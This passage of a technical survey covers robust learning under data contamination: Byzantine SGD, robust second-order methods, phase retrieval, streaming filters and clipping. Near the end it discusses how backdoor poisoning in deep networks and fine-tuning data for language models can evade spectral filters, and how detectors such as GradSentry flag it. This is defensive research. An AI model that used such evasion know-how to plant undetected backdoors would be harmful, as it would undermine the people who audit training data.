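1. Descend until the estimated gradient is no longer than 3Δ.
2. Move to a random point nearby and descend from there for a limited number of steps.
3. If the parameters travel far enough, treat the old point as a saddle and return to step 1 from the new position.
4. If they stay close in every one of several rounds, return the old point.

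Judging an escape by distance avoids having to estimate the loss robustly as well.

The theorem assumes that the gradient and Hessian of the risk change at bounded rates, and that the estimate is within Δ of the true gradient at every w. If both rates are at most 1, the algorithm finds a point where the gradient is at most 4Δ long and no direction has curvature below about

−(Δ²d)^(1/5),

leaving out constants and logarithms. It takes about 1/Δ² steps. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with access only to such gradients can guarantee a gradient shorter than Δ/2 or a curvature above −√Δ/2.

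The bound depends on the dimension d because a random nudge of length r moves the parameters only about r/√d along any given direction. The curvature here is never below −1, so the bound is informative only if d is less than about 1/Δ². With Δ = √ε, that means fewer than about 100 parameters at 1 percent contamination.

The value of Δ depends on how the central machine combines the gradients. When clean gradients have Gaussian-like tails and a spread of 1, spectral filtering achieves √(α/n) + √(d/(nm)), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1000 parameters and m = 1000 workers, 1 percent of them Byzantine (α = 0.01), and n = 100 examples per worker, this expression equals 0.11. The coordinate-wise median has a bound of 3.5 in the same case.

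*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces SafeguardSGD, an algorithm that uses workers' past behavior to decide which ones to exclude. It adds up each worker's gradients over two time windows and permanently excludes any worker whose sum lies too far from a typical one. It then averages the remaining workers' gradients and adds a little random noise to each step. If honest gradients deviate from the true one by at most 1, their sums over 10,000 steps spread by about 100. A constant bias of 0.1 shifts a worker's sum by 1000 over the same period, even though none of its individual gradients looks unusual.

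The theorem requires α < 1/2 and, from every honest worker, a fresh unbiased gradient at each step. Let τ be the desired accuracy. After about

(α² + 1/m)·d·(f(w₀) − min f)/τ⁴

steps, a constant fraction of the visited points have a gradient no longer than τ and no curvature below −√τ. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, d = 1000, τ = 0.1 and an initial excess risk of 1, this is 200,000 steps, or 20 million gradients, apart from constants and logarithms. Without Byzantine workers it would be half as many. A guarantee about the gradient alone doesn't need the factor d and takes about 200 steps.

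The error has no floor that depends on α, because more steps always allow a smaller τ. This advantage doesn't extend to a fixed training set with some corrupt examples. If each example were treated as a worker, an unusual clean example would drift away from the others as steadily as a corrupt one, because its gradient at a given w never changes. The bound of 1 on the deviation applies to the whole vector. With 1000 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the deviation is typically about 32, and the number of steps needed grows accordingly.

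### Estimating the Hessian

In *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing*, Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) made the error independent of the dimension for contaminated data sets. They applied a robust mean estimator to the examples' flattened Hessians as well as their gradients, as Ioannou and colleagues did for convex problems. If the estimated gradient is small but the Hessian has a clearly negative eigenvalue, the algorithm steps along the corresponding eigenvector with a random sign.

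This resolves the example at the start of the section. At the saddle of f, the curvature in y is −1, so an estimate with an error of 0.1 is still at most −0.9. The algorithm can then identify the direction that leads away from the saddle and take a step long enough to leave the region that the adversary controls.

Let σ_g² bound the variance of the clean gradients in every direction, and let σ_H² do the same for the clean Hessians, flattened into vectors. The theorem also requires bounded gradients and Hessians that change at bounded rates, and all iterates must stay in a region where these bounds hold. Under strong contamination, the algorithm finds a point where the gradient has length of order σ_g√ε and the curvature in every direction is at least about −σ_H√ε.

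The new method needs about d²/ε examples, or 100 million for d = 1000 and ε = 0.01, and each example's Hessian has a million entries. With these values, its curvature bound is 0.1 if σ_H = 1, compared with about (εd)^(1/5) = 1.6 for the gradient-only method of Yin and colleagues.

A point with a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature can still be a poor local minimum. In some problems, however, every exact point of this kind is a global minimum. Li and colleagues work out one of them, low-rank matrix sensing. The task is to recover an unknown d × d matrix M* of rank r from measurements

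yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M*⟩ + noise,

where ⟨A, M⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The clean matrices Aᵢ have independent standard Gaussian entries, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the adversary may corrupt both Aᵢ and yᵢ.

If M* = U*U*ᵀ for some d × r matrix U*, one can search for a matrix U that minimizes ½‖UUᵀ − M*‖², which equals the risk up to a constant. For d = r = 1 and M* = 1, this objective is ½(u² − 1)², which has the same double well as f.

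Without noise, the algorithm recovers M* exactly despite the corruption. The variance of the gradients is at most proportional to ‖UUᵀ − M*‖², so the robust estimates become more accurate as UUᵀ approaches M*, as in noiseless linear regression. The algorithm uses the Hessian only to get close to a solution. From there, robust gradient descent converges geometrically and requires only dr/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. With moderate noise, the final error in estimating M* is of order Ks√ε, where K is Γ, a known upper bound on the scale of M*, divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of M*.

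The theorem requires the contamination rate ε to be very small, at most a constant times 1/(K³r³). It also requires Γ to be at least 36 times the largest singular value, so K is at least 36 and K³ is at least 46,656. If the unstated constant is 1, the limit for r = 1 is at most about two corrupt examples in 100,000. The whole procedure uses about d²r²/ε examples, or about a billion for d = 100, r = 1 and ε = 0.00001.

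An exponential-time method would need only about dr/ε examples, or 10 million. Li and colleagues give statistical-query evidence that efficient algorithms cannot succeed with substantially fewer than d² examples, even for r = 1. This evidence applies only when d is very large, because of a factor that grows exponentially as ε falls, as with their colleagues' 2026 lower bound for regression.

### Phase retrieval

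A good starting point can make the Hessian unnecessary. In phase retrieval the response is

y = (w*·x)² + noise,

so the sign of w*·x is lost. The problem arises in X-ray crystallography, where detectors measure the intensity of a wave but not its phase. Since w* and −w* give the same responses, recovering either one counts as success.

The risk ¼E[((w·x)² − y)²] has saddles at every vector of length ‖w*‖/√3 perpendicular to w*. In high dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to w*, so a random start of that length is usually near a saddle. For ‖w*‖ = 1, d = 1000 and standard Gaussian inputs, the gradient at such a start typically has norm about 0.04. The per-example gradients have a standard deviation of about 1.9 along w*, even without noise. One percent contamination can therefore cause an error of about 0.19 in the gradient estimate, which is easily enough to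 mask the direction away from the saddle.

Buna and Rebeschini (2024), in *Robust Gradient Descent for Phase Retrieval*, start close to a solution instead. They use the fact that the risk is strongly convex within a distance ‖w*‖/9 of w* or −w*. (They give the smallest curvature there as 4‖w*‖², but this holds only along w*. Across it, the curvature at w* is 2‖w*‖², and the smallest value in the ball is about 1.3‖w*‖². The argument still works with a different constant.)

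To find this region, they look at the vectors yx. For standard Gaussian inputs and noise of variance s², the covariance matrix of yx is

(3‖w*‖⁴ + s²)I + 12‖w*‖²w*w*ᵀ.

If ‖w*‖ = s = 1, the variance is 16 along w* and 4 in every perpendicular direction, so the top eigenvector gives the direction of w* up to sign. The mean of y is ‖w*‖², which gives the length. Both the eigenvector and the mean must be estimated robustly, and the eigenvector is harder to compute.

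| Robust start | Tolerated ε | Examples for the start | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buna and Rebeschini, robust mean of each column of yxxᵀ | order 1/d | d² | polynomial |
| The same paper, robust covariance of yx | constant | d | exponential |
| Das and Batra, truncation and filtering | constant | d | n²d |

The rates omit logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε and the noise. The first method tolerates so little contamination because it estimates d vectors separately and the errors add up.

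In *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption*, Das and Batra (2026) made the initialization efficient for a constant ε. They discard or shorten the longest vectors yx, then apply a filter designed for finding top eigenvectors. The cutoff must be low enough for the filter to work but high enough to preserve the direction of w*. This balance is easy to get wrong. Das and Batra found a false probability bound in an earlier proof of the noiseless case by Dong and co-authors, and Dong's group has since announced a corrected version.

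From the starting point, robust gradient descent runs as it does for convex risks, with about d log d fresh examples per step. The proof must also show that no step leaves the convex region, so the gradient error has to be small compared with the region's radius as well as its curvature. The final distance to w* or −w* is of order

s√ε/‖w*‖

for large samples. A longer w* helps because the noise in the gradient grows in proportion to ‖w*‖ but the curvature grows with its square. If the mean of the noise is unknown, Buna and Rebeschini subtract the examples from each other in pairs, which cancels the mean but can double the contaminated share.

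### Single-index models

Phase retrieval is a single-index model, y = h(w*·x) plus noise, with the link function h(z) = z². The May 2026 method of Das and colleagues, described earlier for logistic curves, uses the same two stages for many other links. It also covers curves that both fall and rise, including GELU and Swish, two common neural network activation functions. The inputs are again standard Gaussian, and ‖w*‖ = 1.

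The link function has to satisfy two conditions, one for each stage. Let Z be a standard Gaussian variable. The first stage looks for the direction in which yx has the largest mean square. The matrix of these mean squares is

(s² + E[h(Z)²])I + 2c·w*w*ᵀ, with c = E[h′(Z)² + h(Z)h″(Z)].

Its top eigenvector is w* if c is positive, which roughly means that responses must tend to be larger in magnitude when w*·x is far from zero. For h(z) = z², c is 6. For h(z) = cos z, c is −0.14, so w* is the direction with the smallest mean square and the method would search in the wrong direction.

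The condition for the second stage ensures that the convex region is large enough. At w*, the curvature of the squared loss is E[Z²h′(Z)²] along w* and E[h′(Z)²] across it. Let μ be the smaller of these, which must be positive. The Hessian changes at a rate of at most 3√15·M₁M₂ as w moves away from w*, where M₁ and M₂ measure the typical size of h′ and h″ through their fourth moments. The curvature therefore stays above μ/2 within any radius R that satisfies

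6√15·R·M₁M₂ ≤ μ.

All these quantities are one-dimensional averages, so R does not depend on d.

The robust eigenvector method finds a direction whose mean square is within a fraction of about √ε of the largest. Tilting the direction by a small angle θ lowers the mean square only in proportion to θ², so the first stage's error is of order ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this error is 0.32, and descent reduces it to 0.1s.

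For descent to begin inside the convex region, ε must be smaller than R⁴, up to constants. This is much more restrictive than "a constant fraction" suggests. For h(z) = z², the condition above gives R ≈ 0.032, so R⁴ is about one in a million. Buna and Rebeschini calculated a radius of 1/9 for this link, which raises R⁴ to about 1.5 in 10,000. The algorithm may tolerate more contamination, but Das and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

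An eigenvector also doesn't distinguish w* from −w*. The sign doesn't matter in phase retrieval, but for a logistic or GELU link only w* is correct, and the published pseudocode doesn't choose between them. A robust mean of the scalar y(v·x), where v is the eigenvector, would determine the sign for these links, because the scalar's expected value is E[h′(Z)]·(v·w*).

With a GELU or Swish activation, the model is a single artificial neuron, so the theorem covers neurons with corrupt inputs and responses. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* handles a neuron with a hard threshold under the same kind of corruption. Its algorithm first finds the most influential inputs, then learns the large weights and the remaining weights with separate procedures.

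*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) studies a neuron that must perform well on several groups of data whose proportions may shift. It guarantees a squared parameter error of at most a constant times the optimal loss, plus an arbitrarily small amount, provided that only the labels are corrupt. Das and colleagues name models with several interacting weight vectors as an open problem. These include the gated units in many language models, which multiply two different projections of the input.

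### When a local guarantee becomes global

In matrix sensing, a local guarantee is enough because every critical point that is not a solution has a direction in which the curvature is negative by more than the error of the Hessian estimate. The margin is proportional to the smallest nonzero singular value of M*, which is one reason the tolerable contamination falls so quickly as K grows.

Methods for phase retrieval and single-index models instead use a simple statistic to find a starting point in a region around the solution where the objective is convex. The region's radius must not shrink as d grows, because contamination leaves an error in the starting point that no amount of data can remove. Inside the region, the scatter of the clean gradients must be small enough relative to the curvature for each step to bring w closer to w*.

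A user cannot verify these properties from the corrupted data alone. The proofs rely on the assumptions that the model is correct and that the inputs or measurement matrices are Gaussian. For single-index models, Das and colleagues leave open whether the same approach works even for non-Gaussian inputs with equally light tails.

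## Data streams and online learning, 2020 to 2026

The spectral filter and Sever both process the same examples several times, but a model that learns from a data stream sees each example only once, as when a spam filter updates on every new email. By the time a program has computed the direction along which the gradients vary most, the gradients it needs to score are no longer available.

Keeping everything avoids the problem but takes a lot of memory. The table assumes n = 1,000,000 examples, d = 1000 parameters and four bytes per number.

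| What the program stores | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| All per-example gradients | 1 billion | 4 GB |
| Their covariance matrix | 1 million | 4 MB |
| 1000 filters, each a direction and a threshold | 1 million | 4 MB |
| One gradient | 1000 | 4 kB |

The matrix is small here, but it grows with the square of d.

### A filter that reads each example once

In *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022), Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues store the filters instead of the examples. A filter such as "delete x if v·x > t" takes only d + 1 numbers to store. But the usual algorithm can need about d rounds of filtering, because an adversary can spread the outliers over d perpendicular directions and each round handles only one direction. Storing d filters brings the total back to about d² numbers.

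Their algorithm therefore filters along many directions at once. It multiplies a random vector about log d times by the excess covariance, which is roughly the covariance matrix minus what clean data would produce. After ten multiplications, a direction with half the largest excess shrinks by a factor of 1024 relative to the top direction, while one with 95 percent of the largest excess keeps 60 percent of its relative size. The resulting vector mixes all the suspicious directions, and the number of filtering rounds grows only as a power of log d.

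Multiplying a vector v by a covariance matrix doesn't require storing the matrix. For each example x, the program computes the number v·(x − μ), where μ is the mean, and adds that multiple of x − μ to a running sum. But ten multiplications by the same matrix would take ten passes over the data, so the algorithm uses fresh examples for each. With the data scaled so that the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

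1. Find a rough center from the first examples, and give weight zero to anything much farther from it than √(d/ε).
2. From now on, compute the weight of each new example from the filters in memory.
3. Estimate the weighted mean and the largest excess variance from fresh examples. If the excess is below a constant, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, multiply several random vectors by the excess covariance about log d times, with a new batch of examples each time.
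5. Score examples by their squared projections onto these vectors, counting low scores as zero. Lower the weights of high-scoring examples just enough to make the average weighted score small.
6. Store the vectors and the strength of the reduction, then go back to step 2.

With about d²/ε examples, the algorithm's error is of order √ε with probability at least 9/10, and its memory is proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors. It needs this many examples because it has to estimate the covariance from each batch to a relative accuracy of about 1/√d. At d = 1000 and ε = 0.01, the bound gives 100 million examples, a hundred times the length of the stream in the table. A filter with stored data needs about 100,000.

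The logarithmic factors also matter, because with every unspecified constant set to 1, the published settings call for 119 rounds with about 246,000 vectors each. These vectors would take 117 GB, far more than the data. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) remark in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* that a single random direction per round also works, which would take about 0.5 MB for 119 rounds. For Gaussian data with identity covariance under Huber contamination, their own streaming algorithm reaches the best possible error, of order ε, with memory of order d plus a power of 1/ε.

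The single-pass theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, within ε of the clean one. The adversary may choose this distribution with full knowledge of the algorithm, and may remove clean data as well as add bad data, but cannot react to the sample. If the number of passes over the data can grow as a power of log d, the filter withstands strong contamination with the examples in any order, and about d/ε examples are enough. The 2022 paper leaves open whether one pass with less than d² memory can withstand an adversary who controls the order.

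### Streaming gradients

Robust gradient descent suits data streams because its analysis assumes new examples at every step. Diakonikolas and colleagues used their filter as the gradient estimator in the algorithm of Prasad and colleagues. Each step still needs about d²/ε examples, as with the original estimator. However, the error no longer contains the factor √(log d), and memory use falls from order d² to order d.

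Suppose the permitted parameters are bounded and the clean gradients at w have variance at most a²‖w − w*‖² + b² in every direction. The convergence theorem of Prasad and colleagues for strongly convex risks then applies, with α of order a√ε and β of order b√ε. The program doesn't require the variance at each w as an input, because it can try several scales. In linear regression, the condition α < m again limits ε to about 1/κ².

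For logistic regression with ‖w*‖ below a constant, a = 0 and the error is of order √ε, provided the inputs have bounded variance and are not concentrated near a hyperplane. Das and colleagues point out that this streaming method runs in nearly linear time but needs about d² examples, while Sever's guarantee for logistic loss requires about d.

### Clipping at a quantile

Merad and Gaïffas (2023), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, criticize the streaming filter as hard to implement and propose a much simpler update:

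w ← w − η·g·min{1, τ(w)/‖g‖}.

The clipping level τ(w) is the p-quantile of the lengths of clean gradients at the current w, so a fraction p of them have length at most τ(w). In linear regression, gradients are long when w is far from w*, so τ(w) is larger there. A fixed clipping level can make progress very slow when w starts far from w*. With a fixed level c = 1 and step size η = 0.1, each step moves w by at most 0.1, so covering a distance of 100 takes at least 1000 steps.

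Choosing p involves the same trade-off as choosing a fixed clipping level, and the analysis favors p = 1 − ε. Assume that for some q > 1, the noise in clean gradients satisfies

(E‖g − ∇R(w)‖^q)^(1/q) ≤ A‖w − w*‖ + B.

Near w*, the noise then raises the (1 − ε)-quantile to at most about Bε^(−1/q). A share ε of the gradients is corrupt, so they shift the average by at most about Bε^(1−1/q), and clipping adds a bias of the same order. For a strongly convex risk and small steps, the typical distance to w* settles at order Bε^(1−1/q)/m. This result covers noise with infinite variance (q < 2). For a nonconvex risk, the typical gradient length settles at order Bε^(1−1/q) if A = 0 and the region where gradients are small is bounded.

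The theorem for strongly convex risks also requires ε^(1−1/q) to be below order m/(L + A), and both A and B grow with √d. With 1000 uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and q = 2, A is about 31.6 and B is about 31.6 times the noise in the responses. The exact condition then allows only about 0.025 percent of examples to be corrupt. Using fourth moments (q = 4) raises the limit to about 0.3 percent.

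The quantiles of the clean gradients' lengths cannot be observed, so the practical version stores the lengths of the last S gradients, clean or corrupt, and clips at their p-quantile. Merad and Gaïffas recommend keeping p below about 1 − 2ε, though values of 0.1 to 0.2 worked best in their strongly convex tests. In linear regression with 128 parameters, quantile clipping made fast progress and reached good final accuracy, while fixed clipping levels were slow or needed tuning. In logistic regression, no method came close to the true parameters. With 2 percent corruption, quantile clipping also trained networks with one hidden layer more steadily than fixed clipping.

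### What the adversary knows

The adversary in the quantile-clipping theorem is stronger than a fixed mixture in that the corrupt gradients may depend on the current w. An even better-informed adversary remembers all past data and every answer the learner gave. In *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries*, Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal (2025) report that, for some statistics of a stream, the best known algorithms are exponentially worse against an adversary with full memory than against one who fixes the stream in advance. They design efficient algorithms for adversaries who can react but remember little.

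Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, allow a full memory in linear regression. In each of T rounds, the adversary chooses an input x of length at most 1, using everything that has happened so far. The learner predicts the response and then sees it. With probability ε the response is arbitrary, and otherwise it is w*·x plus noise with light tails and standard deviation s. For any ε below one half, their learner's root mean square error in predicting w*·x is of order

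sε√log(1/ε)

for large T, or 0.021s at ε = 0.01. It does not depend on the range of the responses, given by the bound r on ‖w*‖.

No method that minimizes a convex loss, including the Huber loss, can guarantee this. In the hard case, the mean squared error of any such method is at least of order ε³rs. Ignoring constants, this is 0.01 for ε = 0.01, s = 1 and r = 10,000, compared with 0.0005 for the new method.

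For ε below one third, the method alternates between fitting weighted least squares and lowering the weights of examples with large residuals. The weights must preserve at least about a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs' mean square in every direction, so the method cannot discard all the examples informative about a rare direction. To predict online, the learner keeps its current parameters until a robust fit to recent rounds disagrees with them, then uses the disagreement to rule out part of the parameter space. Its predictions become good after a limited number of these updates.

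The random timing of the corruption is essential. Suppose x = 1 in 100 of 10,000 rounds and x = 0 in the rest. Random corruption at ε = 0.01 affects about one of the 100 informative responses, but an adversary who chooses the rounds can corrupt all 100 and remove all information about w*. An adversary who corrupts random rounds but can also change x can do just as much damage, because about 100 false examples with x = 1 can cancel the true ones.

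Chen and colleagues extend the method to contextual bandits, in which the learner picks one of K actions in each round and sees only the loss of that action, as when a website chooses which article to show. The average excess loss over the best fixed policy is of order sε√(K log(1/ε)), or 0.068s for K = 10 and ε = 0.01. Both results require knowing an upper limit on ε in advance.

### Corruption budgets

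Other theorems limit the total corruption and let the adversary decide when to use it. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, consider a learner that faces a new convex loss in each of T rounds and receives one gradient per round, of which k may be false. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of some fixed parameter vector v. If clean gradients have length at most G, their algorithm's regret is of order

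‖v‖G(√T + k),

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do essentially better. With T = 10,000, the first 100 corrupt gradients at most double the bound.

Clipping at G is not enough when the parameters are unrestricted. In one simulation, the loss was |w − 1| in all 400 rounds, and Zhang and Cutkosky reversed the sign of the gradient in rounds 300 to 319. The false gradients were as long as the true ones, so clipping at G would not change them. They still drove a standard algorithm, which accelerates when gradients keep pointing the same way, exponentially far from 1. The remedy is a penalty on large parameters, scaled to kG, so the algorithm needs k as an input. If G is unknown, the regret grows by a further (‖v‖² + G²)k.

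Gösgens and Van Parys (2025), in *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors*, instead minimize one fixed convex function and limit the sum of the squared lengths of the gradient errors to γ². Let D bound the initial distance to the minimizer. After N steps, the standard method with constant steps and averaging can end at least

γ²D/(8G√(N + 1))

above the minimum. Their step sizes guarantee at most DG(1 + γ/G)/√(N + 1). For G = D = 1, N + 1 = 10,000 and γ = 50, the standard method can finish 3.1 above the minimum, although it started at most 1 above it. The new guarantee is about 0.5. The first step is a fiftieth of what the best schedule for clean gradients would use, and the last is about 33 times as large. Choosing these steps requires knowing γ/G.

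Reversing a share ε of the gradients uses a budget of γ = 2G√(εN). The second guarantee is then of order DG√ε for large N, while the average regret in the first is of order ‖v‖Gε. The budget on squares permits a more harmful attack, in which the adversary adds an error of length 0.5 to all 10,000 gradients instead of reversing 625 gradients of length 1.

### Certificates against an attacker who watches training

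*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do to a particular learner. At each step, with probability ε, the learner receives a point that the attacker chose from a permitted set after observing all of training so far. The learner's next parameters depend only on the current ones and the new point, so training is a Markov decision process, and the attacker cannot increase the long-run average damage by remembering earlier steps.

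Let ℓ(w) be the damage at parameters w, and let λ be any function of w. The long-run average damage is at most the largest value, over all w and all permitted poison points, of

E[λ(w′)] + ℓ(w) − λ(w),

where w′ is the next parameter vector. Over a long run, the changes in λ average out to zero, so the average of this expression equals the average damage and cannot exceed its maximum. Bose and colleagues search for the quadratic λ that gives the lowest limit.

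The running mean w ← (1 − η)w + ηz illustrates the certificate. Let the clean mean be 0, let poison points lie within distance b of it, and let the loss be ℓ(w) = ‖w‖². For very small η, choosing λ(w) = ‖w‖²/η gives an upper bound of ε²b² on the loss. An attacker who always sends the same point at distance b reaches this bound, so adapting to the learner gives the attacker no advantage here. The certificate bounds the damage to the mean but does not reduce it. If b is √d, the typical length of a clean point, the error is still ε√d, as with norm pruning.

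For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues use the certificate to choose the learning rate and regularization strength, balancing the certificate against the loss on clean data. They tuned these settings on some pairs of image classes and tested them on others, with 1 to 5 percent poisoned data. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, three kinds of attack did less damage than the certificate's upper limit, as they must if the limit is valid, but these tests don't show how much damage a better attack could do. They also tested a linear model that predicts human ratings of chatbot answers from fixed text features, but left deep networks to future work.

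### Corruption in bursts

All these methods need some advance limit on the corruption, but they differ in whether the corrupt examples may arrive together.

| Result | When corruption occurs | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming filter, one pass | at random | ε |
| Quantile clipping | at random | ε, to choose p |
| Chen and colleagues | at random | upper limit on ε |
| Bose and colleagues | at random | ε and the permitted poison |
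| Zhang and Cutkosky | whenever the adversary likes | k, and G for the better bound |
| Gösgens and Van Parys | whenever the adversary likes | γ/G |

The bound of Jiang and colleagues for clipped descent with q corrupted gradients also allows any timing.

A burst of poisoned examples can do far more damage than the same number scattered through the stream. In the running mean with η = 0.01, 100 poison points spread evenly over 10,000 steps shift the estimate by about 0.01b. If they are the last 100 points, they shift it by 0.63b. Quantile clipping has a similar weakness. With a buffer of 100 lengths and p = 0.9, eleven huge gradients in a row raise the clipping level to their own length. Random corruption at 1 percent would almost never put eleven in the buffer at once.

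Shuffling stored data breaks up such bursts, but a stream allows only limited shuffling. A program that holds 1000 examples and releases them in random order spreads a burst over roughly the next few thousand steps, which helps little if the burst is that long.

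## Why the theorems' conditions fail in deep networks

The theorems on data streams mostly concern models with a single weight vector. Deep networks have many layers of weights, but Sever's theorem formally covers them because it allows nonconvex losses. A convenient test case is ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers and about 11 million parameters. It can be trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small color photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes.

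Ordinary training satisfies one condition of the theorem, since it reaches weights at which the average training gradient is small. The conditions on the clean gradients are much harder to satisfy.

### Memory and sample size

Sever's matrix of centered gradients would have 50,000 rows and 11 million columns, which takes 2.2 terabytes at four bytes per entry. A program can avoid storing the matrix by recomputing the gradients whenever it needs them, but this requires extra passes over the data. Filtering the coordinates in separate chunks also saves memory, but it weakens the defense because an adversary can bias every chunk. According to *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023), the total error grows with the square root of the number of chunks. With 11,000 chunks of 1000 coordinates, it can be about 105 times as large.

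The number of examples required is a more serious problem. Sever's general sample-size result requires at least the order of d/ε examples, or 1.1 billion images at ε = 0.01, 22,000 times the size of the training set. If the clean gradients had variance 1 in every direction, the average of 50,000 of them would differ from the population gradient by about √(11,000,000/50,000) ≈ 15, while the contamination term √ε is only 0.1. The result also assumes that gradients change smoothly with the weights, which is false for ResNet-18 because the gradient jumps when a unit's input crosses zero.

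### A variance bound at every setting of the weights

The bound σ² must hold at every permitted w, because nobody knows in advance where training on poisoned data will end. Even a tiny network has no such bound if its weights are unrestricted. Suppose a network with weights a and b outputs abx, and the loss is half the squared error. At a = 0, the gradient with respect to a is −ybx, so doubling b doubles the gradient's spread. Restricting the weights to a bounded set makes σ finite, but σ must then be large enough for the worst point in the set.

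At any single w, the variance also differs enormously between directions. In *DOME*, Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2025) measured the covariance of centered per-example gradients in a small residual network with 78,000 parameters after ten passes over CIFAR-10. They found about ten very large eigenvalues, one for each class, then on the order of 100 further outliers (the number of classes squared), and a fairly flat bulk of small eigenvalues.

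The classes explain much of this pattern. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the per-example gradient is

J(x)ᵀ(p − e_y),

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, e_y has a 1 for the labeled class and zeros elsewhere, and J(x) describes how the network's outputs respond to its weights. Images of the same class tend to have similar gradients, so the differences between classes create a few directions of large variance. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which wider layers added no outlier directions, only more eigenvalues near zero.

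For a larger network, a trained ResNet-50 with ten classes, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight leading Hessian eigenvalues between 20.5 and 828.6 and a median of 0.0134 in the bulk. The main part of the Hessian equals the second-moment matrix of the gradients only if the labels follow the network's predicted probabilities, so these eigenvalues are a rough guide to the relative sizes of the gradient variances. If the variances equaled the eigenvalues, Sever would have to allow for a variance of almost 10,000 in every direction. One percent of outliers could then shift the average by about 10 along a typical bulk direction. A filter given the variance in that direction would limit the shift to about 0.04.

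These large directions also occur earlier in training. For a classification problem with data drawn from several clusters, *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) proves that outlier eigenvalues exist at every point in the parameter space when the clusters are far enough apart relative to the noise.

Diakonikolas and colleagues centered the gradients separately for each class in their spam experiments. This removes the differences between class averages, but it also lets an attacker concentrate the poison in one class. If 500 poisoned images all carry the same label as 5000 clean ones, they make up only 1 percent of the data set but 9 percent of that class, and the proof for Sever covers at most about 3 percent.

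The opposite problem is that the filter may delete rare clean images, as it deleted some of the people in the European genetic data. This can make the network generalize worse. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) points out that some theoretical work suggests networks need to memorize rare examples to generalize well.

### Networks that fit every training point

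A large network can often fit its whole training set, including the poisoned examples. The vector p − e_y is then nearly zero for every image, and so are the gradients. When the probability of the labeled class rises from 0.1 to 0.999, the vector's length falls by a factor of at least 670. If J(x) stays about the same size, the outlier score falls by a factor of more than 400,000.

Sever then stops after its first round and returns the poisoned network. In support vector machines, outliers with zero gradient became detectable after Sever removed others. With the deep network, Sever removes nothing, so retraining would give much the same result.

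The population gradient also need not be small when the training gradient is. Suppose the network fits every training image but confidently misclassifies 5 percent of new ones. Scaling down all its outputs would reduce its loss on those mistakes and hardly change its loss on the rest, so the population gradient is not zero. Sever's condition that the two gradients differ by at most σ√ε can then hold only if σ is large enough, and increasing σ weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

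Rescaling the tiny gradients may not restore the signal. Near zero training error, the last-layer features of images with the same label tend to converge to a common point (neural collapse). In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) observed that the features of CIFAR-10 images with a trigger moved close to those of the attacker's chosen class. If a poisoned image has the same label as a clean one and almost the same features, its last-layer gradient is almost the same too.

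Granziol also proves a related result for kernel regression, a simplified model of very wide networks. Let r be the distance between a triggered input and a cluster of poisoned examples, and let ℓ be the distance over which the kernel treats inputs as similar. If the poison changes the output by Δ, it adds curvature of

(r²/ℓ⁴)Δ²

with respect to the input. With ℓ = Δ = 1, reducing r from 1 to 0.1 reduces the curvature from 1 to 0.01, while the change in output stays the same. This concerns input curvature rather than the parameter gradients that Sever inspects, so it supports the worry about spectral defenses without proving that Sever must fail.

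### Filtering before or during training

Filtering early in training avoids the vanishing gradients, but mislabeled and clean images both usually have large errors at that stage, and a randomly initialized network has not yet learned features that separate them. Starting from a pretrained network works better.

In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) score examples before fine-tuning the language model Llama-2-7B. For each example, they compute the output layer's gradient matrix and measure how evenly its 16 largest singular values are distributed. They flag examples with an unusually even distribution. In their main tests, 10 percent of the examples were poisoned, and the method found all of them in each of the 16 combinations of data set and attack. On one question-answering set with rare words as triggers, it also flagged about 80 clean examples for every 100 poisoned ones.

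Because this score does not compare examples with one another, it can work even when most of the data are poisoned. However, it assumes that poisoned gradients spread over more directions than clean ones. Sever's theorem, by contrast, places conditions only on the clean data.

Filtering at every step acts while the poison is still affecting the weights. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) makes this much faster with RandEigen. RandEigen first projects the gradients at random onto a number of dimensions proportional to log d, approximately preserving the distances between them. With the paper's settings, this reduces 11 million coordinates to about 1600, so the gradients of all 50,000 images take 0.3 GB. RandEigen then filters until the largest variance almost stops changing, so the user does not need to know σ. Without an attack, it lowered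 accuracy by at most two percentage points.

The proof still assumes that the clean gradients are stable, meaning that deleting a small share of them cannot change their mean or variance much. It bounds the expected error of the version without projection by

√20·(2/ε + 2)

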